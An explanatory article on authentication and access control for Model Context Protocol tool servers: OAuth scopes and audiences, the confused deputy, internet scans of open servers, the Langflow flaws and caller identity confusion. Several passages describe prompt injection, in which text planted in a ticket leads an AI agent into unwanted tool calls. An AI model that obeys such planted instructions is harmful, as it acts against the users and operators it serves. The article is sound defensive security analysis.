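# Authentication and access control between AI clients and tool servers

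## How AI clients call tools, and which checks each call needs

Authentication and access control between AI clients and tool servers determine which AI applications may use which outside tools, and on whose behalf. A language model on its own only produces text, so when someone asks an AI assistant to look up a support ticket or change a file, the application around the model has to call another program to do it. That program must check who is calling and what the caller may do.

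AI clients usually call tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. In MCP, a *tool* is one named operation, such as reading a file. A *server* is the program that offers tools and carries out calls to them. A *client* is the part of the AI application that connects to a server and sends it the model's tool calls. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), a guidance paper from the US National Security Agency (NSA), describes MCP as the de facto standard for communication among AI-driven services. MCP's maintainers reported in their July 2026 release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026) that their main software kits are downloaded close to half a billion times a month.

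For example, a company might run an issue-tracker server with four tools: read a ticket, post a comment, delete a project and add an administrator. The tickets are stored in the company's separate ticket database, an *upstream service* (a service that a tool server calls to do its work). An engineer asks an AI assistant to read ticket 412 and post a short summary under it. The engineer owns the project and is allowed to delete it, but not to add administrators.

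### The path of one call

The engineer types the request into the AI application, which the Model Context Protocol (MCP) documents call the *host*. As with other software, the engineer signs in to the application or to the laptop it runs on. According to an MCP architecture page, the host is responsible for consent, security policy and the connections its clients may open. So if a call to delete a project should wait for the engineer's approval, the host should handle that approval.

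The application gets a list of tools from each connected server and sends these tools to the model along with the request. According to the Model Context Protocol project's overview, the application, called the host, keeps a separate client for each server but merges all their tools into a single registry for the model. The model responds with structured text that names a tool and fills in its inputs, such as the tool for reading a ticket and the ticket number, 412. The application extracts this text and routes it to the client for the issue tracker.

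The model needs no credential at this hop, and its output carries no reliable record of why it chose the call. The model may be acting on the engineer's request, or it may be following an instruction that a stranger wrote into a ticket, an attack known as prompt injection. The host and the server should therefore both treat a call from a model as a request that still needs permission.

The client and server should authenticate each other. The server should prove that it is the company's issue tracker, since the client is about to send it a credential and perhaps confidential text. The client should prove who it is calling for. The server must then check permission for each tool and each ticket, because a caller who is allowed to read ticket 412 may not be allowed to delete the project that contains it.

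On the last hop, the server calls the ticket database and proves its own identity, and the database decides what the server's account may do. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, describe how one program checks the client's credentials and presents different ones upstream, so authorization runs over several hops, often operated by different parties. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, makes a similar point about trust relationships that cross organizational boundaries. The database may receive only the server's identity. It then cannot tell the engineer's call from anyone else's, so the server has to check the engineer's rights itself.

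### Identity and permission are separate checks

*Authentication* establishes who or what is at the other end of a connection, and *authorization* determines what an identified caller may do. The current rules in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* follow the usual web practice of giving the two failures different status codes: 401 when a call has no valid credential, and 403 when the credential is valid but does not cover the operation. For example, an engineer whose sign-in has expired should get a 401 from every tool on the issue tracker. After signing in again, the engineer should still get a 403 when trying to add an administrator without permission to do so.

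A server can authenticate callers without checking what each one is allowed to do, or have permission rules without authenticating callers. If the issue tracker authenticates every employee but then runs any tool they call, an intern can delete every project. A rule that only owners may delete projects doesn't protect them if the server can't verify who is calling. The NSA reports that many MCP implementations omit authentication entirely, and that those that have it often don't enforce roles, for instance by separating the right to read records from the right to delete them. The agency gives no counts for either problem.

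Under the July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol, clients should send a name and version with each request (*Key Changes*, 2026). These don't prove the client's identity, because the client writes them itself and any other program could send the same ones.

### Local servers and remote servers

Where a server runs determines how much checking it must do itself. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) transport pages define two standard *transports*, or ways of carrying messages. Under stdio (standard input and output), the client launches the server as a subprocess and the two exchange messages through the operating system. Under Streamable HTTP, the server listens at a web address and receives each message as a web request.

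A local server typically has a single client, the program that started it, and Zhou and colleagues place the server inside the same trust boundary as the host. Under the specification, such servers should skip the OAuth rules and take their credentials from the *environment*, the settings a program receives when it starts. If the engineer runs the issue-tracker server on a laptop, the environment might hold a personal key to the ticket database. The hop from client to server then needs little proof, because the engineer's own application started the server. The hop from server to database needs more care, because all four tools use the same key for every call the model makes. If the engineer has pasted in an administrator's key, every call runs with an administrator's rights.

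A remote server typically serves many clients and has to tell them apart. Zhou and colleagues note that it has the same access-control duties as any other web application. If the server uses MCP's authorization rules, the client must attach its credential to every HTTP request. MCP's July 2026 revision removed the protocol's opening handshake and sessions, so the server must check each request separately and can't rely on having accepted the same caller earlier. API keys still work for connections to remote servers, though the MCP project recommends OAuth.

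The distinction between the two kinds of server may change, because the Model Context Protocol's August 2026 roadmap proposes a single transport. Local servers would use Streamable HTTP over standard input and output.

### OAuth's roles and what a token carries

OAuth is the web standard that lets a user authorize a program to act at another service without giving it their password. The engineer is the *resource owner*, the person whose access the assistant uses, and the assistant's MCP client is the OAuth client. The issue-tracker server is the *resource server*, which controls access to the tickets. An *authorization server* signs the engineer in, asks for consent and issues the credential. *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) divides the checks between the two servers. The authorization server establishes who the user is and what they have granted, and the resource server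 then checks whether the credential is valid there and whether policy allows the particular call.

The credential is an *access token*, usually short-lived, which the client presents with each call. It comes with one or more *scopes*, which are named permissions. The engineer might grant the assistant a scope for reading tickets and another for posting comments, but not one for deleting projects. Scopes tend to be broad. A scope for posting comments probably covers every ticket the engineer can open, and any finer limits have to come from the server's own policy.

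A token also has an *audience*, which is the server the authorization server issued it for and the only one that should accept it. If the company also runs a calendar server that trusts the same authorization server, the issue tracker should reject a calendar token even when it is genuine, unexpired and belongs to the engineer. Otherwise, whoever controls the calendar server could use the tokens it receives to access the tickets. To prevent this, the client names the intended server when it requests the token, and the server that receives the token checks that name. Dissanayaka observes that binding a token to a server gives no protection without this check.

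### Least privilege and the confused deputy

*Least privilege* is the rule that a caller gets only the permissions its current task needs. For the summary of ticket 412, that means permission to read one ticket and write one comment. Under the current Model Context Protocol text, clients "should" request only the scopes needed for their intended operations. In technical standards, "should" means a strong recommendation that allows exceptions.

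Limiting a client's permissions does little good if the program acting for it has broad permissions. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes the classic example, from Tymshare, a company that sold shared computer time. Around 1977, users there could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write to files in its home directory, which held both its usage statistics and the company's billing records. A user who had learned the billing file's name gave it as the destination for the debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the billing information.

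Hardy finds fault with each of the obvious repairs. The compiler could block debugging output to its own directory, but a user might have a legitimate reason to put a file there. It could block writes to the billing file by name, but then someone would have to update the compiler whenever a new sensitive file appeared. The code was correct when its programmers wrote it, and it became wrong without being changed when the operators added the licence.

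Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, the user who ran it and its own licence, with no way to specify which one it was using for each file. Tymshare added a way to switch between the two, but some programs needed more than two. Hardy preferred a *capability*, a reference that both identifies a file and authorizes its holder to use it. A user can then give the compiler only files that the user may write to.

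A *confused deputy* is a program with legitimate authority that is led to use it for someone who lacks it. Tool servers closely fit this description. For example, a call to the issue tracker identifies a project by a piece of text, but the right to delete that project comes from elsewhere, often from an account the server holds.

### A limit for delegated calls

A delegated call is one that a program makes on a user's behalf. It should have at most the rights common to the user's own rights (U), the client's grant (C) and the task's needs (T):

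allowed rights ⊆ U ∩ C ∩ T

For the engineer's request, with a grant that covers reading and commenting, the limit works out as follows.

| Call | Within the engineer's rights | Within the assistant's grant | Needed for the task | Allowed | Possible with a stored administrator account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read ticket 412 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Comment on ticket 412 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
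| Read an unrelated ticket in the same project | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Delete the project | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Add an administrator | No | No | No | No | Yes |

Servers go wrong on the last column. Suppose the issue-tracker server does all its work through one stored account at the ticket database. That account needs administrator rights, or the tool for adding administrators would not work. When the engineer calls that tool through the assistant, the server verifies that the engineer's token is genuine, current and meant for this server, then carries out the operation under its stored account. The database allows the operation because that account has administrator rights. Every check passed, but none compared the call with the engineer's rights, so the engineer was able to add an administrator without having the right to do so.

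A scope check would have stopped this call, because the engineer never granted the assistant that scope. It would not have helped if the engineer had accepted a wider consent screen and the authorization server had issued the scope without checking whether the engineer held the underlying right. A grant limits only the client, so the user's own rights need a separate check.

Giving the server a new credential for the database isn't enough by itself either. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids servers to forward the client's token and specifies a separate one from the upstream service's own authorization server. Dissanayaka argues that authenticating again at each hop prevents authority from spreading laterally through the chain. This does keep the client's token from reaching services it wasn't meant for. But a separate token with the server's full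 rights complies with the ban on forwarding and still recreates the problem with Hardy's compiler. The new credential must carry the engineer's rights, or the server must look up those rights and refuse calls that exceed them.

The managed MCP servers from commercetools (2026) support both designs, and the customer chooses between them. By default, an agent authenticates with an API credential and can reach every tool the customer has configured. In the other mode, each user signs in, and the server exposes only the configured tools that the user's permissions allow. The default is reasonable for an agent that doesn't act for any particular user, especially if the customer keeps the list of tools short. If several people with different permissions share the agent, only the second mode limits each person to the tools they are allowed to use.

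The task's needs are the hardest part of the limit to enforce. Dissanayaka points out that OAuth records consent once, when the user approves the client, and the agent may then make hundreds of calls the user never pictured. A scope for reading tickets does not distinguish ticket 412 from ticket 413. Some agents run on their own accounts with no user behind the call, so U drops out and the grant has to restrict more of what the agent can do. The project's maintainers acknowledge in the August 2026 roadmap that MCP authorization still centres on a person approving access in a browser, while a growing share of callers are agents running in the cloud.

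### What the specification has required, and when

MCP's launch text, Model Context Protocol (2024), left authentication and authorization out of the core specification and let clients and servers negotiate their own arrangements. Every revision since has added rules for both.

| Revision | Main change to the authorization rules |
|---|---|
| 5 November 2024 | No rules in the core specification |
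| 26 March 2025 | A framework for authorization over HTTP, built on OAuth 2.1 |
| 18 June 2025 | Clients must name the server a token is for; servers must check the audience and must not forward the client's token |
| 25 November 2025 | Client metadata documents become the recommended way for a client to identify itself; clients can request further scopes in steps |
| 28 July 2026 | Clients must check the issuer of a sign-in response when the response names one; dynamic client registration becomes deprecated |

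The March 2025 text, Model Context Protocol (2025), allowed an MCP server to act as an authorization server, issuing its own tokens to clients while obtaining others from a third party. The June revision separated the two roles. Parecki (2025), a contributor to the change, wrote on the day of release that MCP servers no longer issue access tokens or handle user sign-in. The current text still lets an operator host the authorization server alongside the MCP server. The June text, Model Context Protocol (2025), explains that the audience check is needed because a server without it may accept tokens meant for other services.

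Client metadata documents let an authorization server identify an assistant that nobody has registered with it. Assistants are often unregistered when a user first connects them to a server, a problem that older web services seldom had. Under the November 2025 rules (Model Context Protocol, 2025), the client can use a web address as its identifier, and the authorization server reads a short description of the client there. This identifies the client but does not authenticate a particular running copy of the assistant, a distinction that Dissanayaka says people often blur.

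Clients need to check the issuer because one client may deal with many authorization servers, and an attacker who controls one of them may try to have the client send it a code or token from an honest one. Model Context Protocol's release-candidate post for the July 2026 revision describes this class of attack as more prevalent where a single client talks to many servers. Under the new rule, authorization servers *should* name themselves in their responses, and clients *must* check the name if it is there. For now, the client may continue without the check if an authorization server neither advertises the feature nor sends the name. Clients are already required to check the name when it is present, although Dhamsania (2026), in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, advises checking the issuer "ahead of it becoming mandatory". The maintainers expect to make it mandatory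 later for authorization servers to send the name.

Dhamsania also suspects that servers from MCP's first year still rely on assumptions that the specification has since dropped. This is an inference from the dates, but it is plausible because revising the specification does not update existing servers.

Authorization as a whole is optional in the current Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification, which says that HTTP implementations that support it "should" conform to its rules. Zhou and colleagues overstate the obligation when they call OAuth 2.1 the mandatory framework for HTTP from March 2025 onward. The "must" requirements on audiences and issuers apply only to implementations that use MCP's authorization. Running an issue-tracker server that lets any caller on the internet delete a project would be reckless, but the lack of authorization would not by itself breach the specification.

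Some servers have little to protect, such as one that reports public weather data, and that is one reason to leave the choice open. But a server's purpose can change. The NSA gives the example of a simple weather server that its developers deploy without restrictions, and that someone later repurposes to handle sensitive data about the people or assets at a location.

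## Servers that accept calls from anyone

Some tool servers require no credential. Any client that can reach such a server can list its tools, along with their descriptions and inputs, and call them. If the company's issue tracker ran this way, a stranger could read ticket 412 and delete the project that contains it.

The ticket database wouldn't stop the stranger either. Wiz's *The risk hiding behind exposed MCP servers*, a study from a cloud security company, describes some MCP servers as privileged proxies. They require nothing from the caller, sign in to the upstream service with a stored API key or database password, and pass the result back. Wiz points out that this misuse is hard to detect, because the stored credential is valid and so there are no failed logins or refused requests to set off an alert. It is also hard to investigate. As TrendAI's *MCP Security* notes, an attacker's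 actions appear to come from the server's own trusted account. (TrendAI is the name under which the security company Trend Micro publishes this research.)

Operators have left ordinary web services open in the same way for decades. According to Wiz, open MCP servers are easier to exploit, partly because every server supplies a machine-readable catalogue of its tools and a single generic client works with all of them. MCP was designed this way so that AI applications can use tools they have never seen before. Some servers also offer a whole AI agent as a single tool, and that agent can run commands on the system behind it. If the server doesn't authenticate callers, only the agent's model can refuse a request.

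Wiz says that many MCP servers allow anonymous access by design. A well-built server can also publish its list of tools but refuse anonymous calls to them.

### Counts of open servers

Goldberg's *Exposing the Unseen*, from the security company Knostic, reports 1,862 MCP servers found through Shodan, a search engine for devices and services on the internet. The team checked 119 of them by hand, and all of these listed their tools without authentication. The sample is not representative of all MCP servers, because the team looked for servers that responded to requests without a credential and would have missed most of those that demand one.

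TrendAI's first count, published in July 2025, found 492 servers with neither client authentication nor encrypted traffic. Its *Update on Exposed MCP Servers*, which TrendAI lists as published on 28 April 2026, reports 1,467 such servers but gives no scan date or method.

Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* gives a much larger number for that same day, 12,520 services. Censys, a company that continuously scans the internet, built a probe to find MCP services and record the tools they advertise, but did not call any of the tools. Censys says all the services were accessible without authentication, and 11,379 listed at least one tool.

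Unlike the others, the Fudan University-led survey by Zhou and colleagues also counted servers that require a credential. The team collected 28,715 candidate addresses from Shodan and a similar search engine, FOFA, then tried to open an MCP connection to each and kept the 7,973 that gave a valid reply. Two researchers reviewed a random sample of 100 and found one false positive. Of the 7,973 servers, 3,233 (40.55%) had no authentication, 2,428 (30.45%) used OAuth, and 2,312 (29.00%) used API keys or other fixed tokens.

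| Source | Date | Servers found | How the team found them | What the team verified | Open servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldberg | Not given | 1,862 | Shodan | Tool lists of 119 servers | All 119 checked |
| TrendAI, first count | Published July 2025 | 492 | Own probe | No client authentication or encryption | 492 |
| TrendAI, second count | Published April 2026 | 1,467 | Not described | Not described | 1,467 "exposed" |
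| Censys | 28 April 2026 | 12,520 | Own internet scan | MCP reply and lists of tools | 12,520, of which 11,379 listed tools |
| Zhou and colleagues | Published 2026 | 7,973 | Shodan and FOFA | MCP reply and type of authentication | 3,233 |

These counts do not form a time series, partly because they measure different things. The Fudan figure to compare with the others is 3,233, because the full 7,973 includes servers that require a credential. Censys counted 12,520 services at 8,758 internet addresses, one of which hosted 177 services.

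The counts also depend heavily on the search method. Censys counted more than eight times as many services as TrendAI reported on the same day, although TrendAI's scan may have been some months older. Censys' own total then rose by two thirds in eight days, passing 21,000 by 6 May. It had started scanning only on 24 April, so most of the increase was probably existing MCP servers that its scanners had not yet reached. The two TrendAI counts are the best evidence of a trend because they come from the same company, but without knowing the method behind the second, it's hard to say how much of the tripling is real. Open servers have very likely multiplied since mid-2025, but none of these figures gives a reliable growth rate.

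The Fudan percentage is the best available estimate of how common missing authentication is among servers on the public internet, but it is less precise than its two decimal places imply. The survey kept only servers that gave a valid MCP reply, so it may have missed some that refuse anonymous connections outright, which would make the open share look too high. When the team later examined 1,118 of the OAuth servers for its sign-in tests, it removed 387 as duplicates, such as several addresses for one deployment, and found that another 32 needed no authentication. The full set of 7,973 probably contains many duplicates too. If open servers are duplicated more or less often than the rest, the share of separate deployments that are open could differ noticeably from 40%.

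### How much harm open servers do

Zhou and colleagues examined a random sample of the open servers to see what they exposed. Most were tests or demonstrations and did not appear to hold sensitive data. One was a company's customer-management server, which was meant to be internal but had no authentication. Anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records with customers' names, email addresses, phone numbers and physical addresses. The team reported it to the company and obtained an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. The paper doesn't give the sample size, so readers can't estimate how common such exposures are.

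Wiz has better evidence on frequency, because its researchers called some of the tools. About 70% of the exposed servers in its study gave an anonymous caller their full list of tools, about 42% returned real data when the researchers called a tool, and about 10% exposed a sensitive system behind the server. One server returned a named person's retirement-account balance. Another gave access to an internal issue tracker containing security cases and stored passwords. A few returned temporary credentials for the cloud account they ran in, which can be worse than a data leak because they may open other systems in the account.

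Wiz did not publish the total behind its percentages, so nobody can convert them into a number of servers. Wiz also studied a different population from Zhou and colleagues. It looked at cloud environments, the accounts in which organizations rent computing. It found MCP in 80% of them, and about one in six of that group, or roughly 13% of all the environments, exposed at least one server to the internet. Zhou and colleagues searched the public internet, where hobby projects and abandoned demonstrations are common, so it would be wrong to apply Wiz's 10% to their 3,233 servers. The two studies otherwise agree fairly well, since "real data" includes harmless data and both found that sensitive systems were a minority.

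The gap between 70% and 42% matters for interpreting the other counts because most of them rest on tool lists alone. Censys gives several reasons why an advertised tool might not work, including that the server may be a dummy or that the tool may require a personal token that the listing step did not. Goldberg therefore goes too far in concluding that a server which lists its tools is "fully configured and capable of receiving commands". Wiz didn't call any tools that write or delete, for fear of doing damage, so it is unknown how many of those would have worked for a stranger.

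Tool names are even weaker evidence. Censys sorted services by matching their tool names against text patterns. It counted 1,056 services that appeared to offer direct database queries and 687 that appeared to offer control over a computer system, including about 90 with tools named for running commands. Some of these are surely dangerous, but Censys judged that one of the most alarming servers, which advertised a production database configuration and many API keys, was most likely a *honeypot*, a decoy that researchers set up to attract attackers.

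Automated risk labels based on inspecting the server software itself have a similar problem. In *Rethinking MCP Security*, Chen, An and colleagues (2026) ran existing security scanners on more than 64,000 MCP servers collected from public code. The scanners rated 96.89% of the servers as risky, but fewer than half of the alerts in a sample the team checked by hand were correct.

### What internet scans miss

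A scan from outside finds only servers that are reachable from the public internet. Goldberg notes that many more may be running on private networks, and the Fudan team left internal company networks out of its threat model. A company's network probably holds the servers with the most valuable data, and operators there may feel less need for authentication because outsiders can't connect. That reasoning fails if an attacker takes over a single laptop on the network, if an employee looks for records they have no right to see, or if the network boundary moves, as happened with the customer-management server.

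Scans also miss some public servers. In the Censys data, 38.5% of the services responded only to requests that used the right hostname, so a scan that tries only IP addresses would not find them. No count includes servers that run on a person's own computer and accept only local connections. The published figures therefore undercount some kinds of open server, and they overcount others because they include duplicates and decoys.

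### The Langflow flaws

Langflow, an open-source program for building AI agents and workflows, shows how a default setting can leave a server open. Its users can offer their workflows as tools over MCP. The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (2026) describes a bulletin that IBM, which handles Langflow's vulnerability reports, published on 28 October 2026. The bulletin lists four flaws, and attackers can exploit two of them without an account. One of those two, an authentication failure, has a severity score of 9.8 out of 10.

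Langflow's automatic login setting signs visitors in as administrators without asking for a password. A comment in the code warns that the setting is only for development, but it was on by default. *MCP as the New Attack Surface* (Trent, 2026) reports that an anonymous visitor could obtain a full administrator session.

IBM's *Security Bulletin* on an earlier flaw in the same feature reports that Langflow gave anonymous visitors an administrator's token that lasted 365 days. Trent says that the earlier fixes shortened the token's life but left Langflow issuing tokens to anyone. A shorter life helps when a thief has copied somebody's token and can't get another, but it does little when the thief can get a new one. Langflow needed to authenticate visitors before issuing the token, and no later limit on the token could replace that check.

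Langflow's MCP feature had a related flaw. According to IBM's August 2026 *Security Bulletin*, authentication for MCP projects was set to "none" by default, and when one optional component was switched on, Langflow treated callers without a credential as the administrator. A server has to run an anonymous call under some identity, but it can limit the damage by choosing one with almost no rights instead of the administrator's.

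Version 1.13.0, released on 22 October, fixes the four flaws and turns automatic login off by default. The Hacker News reports that IBM offers no workaround for servers that can't upgrade, and doesn't say in its bulletin whether turning automatic login off protects older versions. As of 30 October, the US government's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used included neither of the flaws that attackers can exploit without an account, but it did include six other Langflow flaws.

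### Why servers end up open

Many of these servers accept calls from anyone partly because their developers designed them to run locally, where they need no login of their own. If someone later puts the same server on a network, it loses the protection of running locally, even though its code hasn't changed.

TrendAI describes the worst case, in which the server stores a password for the data source, listens on a public network address and gives every client the same access. Wiz found a similar pattern. Operators deployed a server with stored credentials, without adding authentication, on a cloud service that was reachable from the internet by default. About 74% of the servers in TrendAI's first count ran on major cloud providers.

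The specification makes authorization optional, which also helps explain why these servers accept calls from anyone, but Wiz considers their age a bigger factor. Nearly all the servers it found used MCP's original version, which had no authorization rules. By contrast, 89.4% of the services Censys found reported the March 2025 version, which does have them. (Censys calls that version the latest stable one, but two newer revisions were already out.) The two studies may have scanned different servers. The scanning software may also have affected the versions servers reported, because the client proposed a version under both releases and the server normally accepted it if it could.

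If Censys is even roughly right, old software can't be the main cause, because thousands of servers had a version with authorization rules and still ran without authentication. This fits with TrendAI's review of a public list of MCP servers, many of which used a popular library that comes with authentication, though very few had it turned on. Developers seem to leave servers open mainly because that's the default. Changing the default, as Langflow did, reaches operators who never read the security advice, with the minor inconvenience that people who relied on automatic login have to set up a password before they upgrade.

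### Local servers and other programs on the machine

A server on a laptop may accept calls from programs other than the application meant to use it. If the server uses stdio, other programs can't ordinarily send it calls, because the channel is private to the client that started the server. But a local server can also use HTTP and listen on a *port*, a numbered entry point for network connections. Developers usually restrict such a server to *localhost*, the address a computer uses to connect to itself. This keeps other computers out, but any program on the same computer can normally connect, including those run by other users of a shared machine. The server can't identify the calling program from the address alone.

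Web browsers are a particular concern because they run code from every site the user visits. Browsers limit what a page from one site may read from another, but a server can relax those limits. IBM's bulletin on the earlier Langflow flaw warns that Langflow's default settings were loose enough to let unrelated websites steal an administrator's token. Restrictions to localhost can also have flaws. AhnLab's *Langflow OSS Security Update Advisory* lists one that let callers bypass such a restriction in Langflow, and recommends installing version 1.11.0 or later.

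A local server that listens on a port should therefore require a credential, even if only one person uses the computer. TrendAI recommends stdio, which doesn't open a port, for servers that don't need to be on a network. Stdio doesn't protect the credentials the server uses upstream, though. TrendAI analysed the source code of more than 19,000 MCP servers and found that 48% recommended keeping secrets in plain-text configuration files. If the engineer's key to the ticket database is in such a file, any program running under the engineer's account can usually read it and call the database without going through the server.

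## Servers that do not check who may use which tool

Some servers require a login but check nothing further. OpenFGA's *Authorization for MCP Servers*, the documentation for an open-source permissions system, points out that any authenticated user can then call any tool. On the issue tracker, the engineer could add administrators using the same valid token used to read ticket 412.

MCP lets a server check permission for each tool separately, but a server does so only if its developer has written the check or its operator has switched it on. The commercetools servers make this check when each user signs in. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) lists the lack of such checks first among MCP's authorization failures, saying that an agent that has authenticated to a server implicitly gains access to every tool on it. The paper goes too far in treating this as a property of the protocol.

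### Hidden tools and approval prompts

A developer might leave the administrator tool off the engineer's list. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) allows a server to tailor its list to the credential on the request, for example by returning only the tools that the caller's scopes permit. This is worth doing because the model won't waste calls on tools that the server would refuse, and because, as Otsuka and colleagues note, a full list exposes capabilities that the agent should never have seen, both to the agent and to any hostile text it reads.

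The list of tools a server sends doesn't restrict which tools a client can call, though. A client may know an unlisted tool's name from public documentation, or it may have fetched its list before the user lost some rights. PortSwigger's *MCP server vulnerabilities*, a training page from a maker of security-testing software, gives the example of a server that hides a tool from some users but still lets them call it.

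In OpenFGA's recommended design, the server identifies the user on every request, looks up whether that user may call the requested tool, and allows or denies the call. It builds the user's list of tools from the same permission records, so the list always matches what the check allows. A gateway in front of the server can also apply rules for each tool. Since July 2026, requests over HTTP must name what they are calling in a header, which a gateway can read without opening the message.

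Approval prompts don't solve the problem either. The current MCP text recommends that clients ask the user to confirm sensitive operations, which protects the engineer from unwanted calls. But an engineer who wants to become an administrator will approve the call, so the prompt doesn't protect the company.

Administrator-level tools also increase the risk from everything else on the same server. A server with even one such tool must hold an account with administrator rights, and Otsuka and colleagues warn that an attacker who compromises the server gets the combined permissions of all its tools. The company could move the tool for adding administrators to a separate server, with its own account and a short list of permitted users. The server for ordinary tickets could then run on an account with far fewer permissions.

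### How one caller's permission passes to another

*Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways MCP servers handle permission. Some servers check nothing. Others check once, store the resulting credential or approval, and reuse it for every later call, whoever sends it. The rest require each caller to obtain their own permission.

The paper calls it *caller identity confusion* when a server reuses permission granted through one caller for calls from another. This can happen without a stolen credential.

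Suppose an administrator and the engineer share one copy of the issue-tracker server. The administrator signs in to use the tool for adding administrators, the server stores the approval, and the call succeeds. The engineer then calls the same tool. If the server keeps all users' approvals in one shared store, it finds the administrator's approval and runs the engineer's call with it.

| How the server handles permission | Engineer calls before anyone has signed in | Administrator signs in and calls | Engineer calls afterwards |
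|---|---|---|---|
| No check | Runs | Runs | Runs |
| One check, stored for everyone | Refused | Runs | Runs with the administrator's permission |
| Check tied to each caller | Refused | Runs | Refused |

With the shared store, the engineer gets a different answer depending on whether the administrator has already signed in. A developer who sees the early refusal could easily conclude that the check works.

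A server can reasonably save time by storing the results of checks, as long as it ties each result to the verified caller and discards it soon enough that people don't keep rights the company has withdrawn.

Each tool call comes from a program acting for a person. An engineer might let a coding assistant delete projects but allow a summarizing assistant only to read tickets. If the server keeps only one approval per person, the summarizing assistant can delete projects too. OpenFGA recommends giving an agent its own identity in the permission records if it should have different permissions from other agents.

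### The study of 6,137 server projects

Huang and colleagues collected 6,137 MCP server projects, written in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript, from two existing datasets of public code. About two thirds were developer tools. Most had attracted little interest. On the code-hosting site GitHub, where users give stars to projects they like, 5,246 had about 50 stars or fewer.

The team built a program called MCPAuthChecker to analyse the servers. It finds the point where a tool call starts to run, traces the code from there to sensitive operations, such as running a command, opening a file or contacting an outside service, and looks for a permission check along the way. If the code contained authorization logic but its effect was unclear, the team ran the server locally and observed whether calls succeeded. The team didn't test live services or use real credentials, so servers that depend on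 an outside account probably couldn't work normally in these tests.

To measure the program's errors, the team sampled 100 projects, half of them in Python, and compared its output with manual checks.

| What the program had to find | Found (Python) | Found (JavaScript/TypeScript) | False positives (Python) | False positives (JavaScript/TypeScript) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | 94.1% | 100% | 7.4% | 8.0% |
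| Authorization | 92.3% | 90.1% | 4.2% | 4.8% |
| Sensitive operations | 94.0% | 96.0% | 9.0% | 8.0% |

Failures to detect authorization matter most because they make a secure server look insecure. If the same error rates held for whole projects, correcting for them would lower the share of servers judged insecure by only about two percentage points. There is more uncertainty about the final verdict on each server, for which the paper gives no error rate. Judging whether code separates one caller from another is harder than recognizing that it contains authorization.

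The program judged 2,846 servers insecure. Huang and colleagues report this as 46.4% of all 6,137 projects, but their results table lists only 2,554 secure projects. The two groups add up to 5,400, about the total that the table's percentages imply. The paper doesn't explain what happened to the other 737. Among the classified projects, the insecure share is 52.7%. Across all 6,137, it could be anywhere from 46.4%, if the other 737 are all secure, to 58.4%, if they are all insecure.

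The totals below follow from the counts and percentages in the paper.

| Group | Classified projects | Insecure | Share insecure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer tools | 3,564 | 1,852 | 52.0% |
| Data science and AI | 399 | 219 | 54.9% |
| API and integration | 333 | 182 | 54.7% |
| Productivity and collaboration | 290 | 155 | 53.4% |
| Web scraping and search | 289 | 159 | 55.0% |
| Databases and storage | 196 | 92 | 46.9% |
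| Security and testing | 119 | 71 | 59.7% |
| Analytics and monitoring | 90 | 56 | 62.2% |
| Cloud and infrastructure | 70 | 32 | 45.7% |
| Other | 50 | 28 | 56.0% |
| *By GitHub stars:* 0–50 | 4,626 | 2,401 | 51.9% |
| 50–100 | 316 | 192 | 60.8% |
| 100–500 | 334 | 181 | 54.2% |
| 500–1,000 | 58 | 29 | 50.0% |
| Over 1,000 | 66 | 43 | 65.2% |

The paper misjudges developer tools because it mixes denominators. Among classified projects, 52% of developer tools are insecure, which is slightly better than average. The paper calls them particularly concerning because 52% looks bad beside 46.4%, a figure with a different denominator. It also says that insecure tools dominate in every category, but its table shows small secure majorities for databases and cloud infrastructure.

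Popularity clearly offers no protection, but it is less clear that the most popular projects are worse. Only 66 of them were classified, and they may be counted as insecure more often because they offer more tools, since a single insecure tool seems to have been enough to count a project as insecure. The team separately reviewed 87 projects with more than 1,000 stars and found eight with authentication problems that could let an attacker run commands on the server. Others had already reported the problems in two of these projects, the developers of a third had fixed theirs, and the remaining five were being disclosed privately. Eight in 87 is probably a better guide to severe danger among popular projects than the 65% figure.

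Among the insecure projects, the table counts 1,279 with no check, 242 that check once and store the result for everyone, and 1,639 that check while running but rely on stored state or on partial checks. Some projects fall into more than one group. The second group shows the clearest form of caller identity confusion, and it makes up only 4.5% of classified projects. Even if every project in the third group also reused stored permission, the two groups would total at most 35%. This contradicts the paper's abstract, which claims that most MCP servers rely on persistent authorization. The study is good evidence that about half of public server projects have missing or unreliable permission checks, but it doesn't establish how many pass one caller's permission to another.

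### One local user, or several sharing a server

Many of these projects may be safe in the setting their developers had in mind. MCP began as a local tool for a single user, according to SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges*. If only the engineer's own application can call a server, as is usual over stdio, and the server holds only the engineer's own credentials, then the caller and the owner of the credentials are the same person. Reusing a stored login without checking the caller therefore gives the engineer no new access.

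This holds only while the server has one user and one client, the agent is permitted to do everything the stored credential allows, and the model follows the engineer's wishes. A manipulated model sends its calls through the proper client, so a check on the caller's identity would not block them.

Huang and colleagues assume an attacker who can send calls to the server after a legitimate user has authorized it. For a stdio server on a laptop, the attacker would normally need access to the laptop first. The paper doesn't separate local from remote servers in its results, and its tests used a proxy that gave both kinds the same interface. The 2,846 projects are therefore better understood as code that would be unsafe to share than as servers that strangers can exploit today.

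A team that finds the engineer's server useful might use a bridging program to put it on the company network. Everyone on the team then acts with the engineer's rights. A company login in front of the server keeps outsiders away, but the intern still has the engineer's rights unless the login passes on the user's identity and the server checks it. The team could instead run a separate copy of the server for each person, with that person's own credential. This uses more computing resources but doesn't require changing the server's code.

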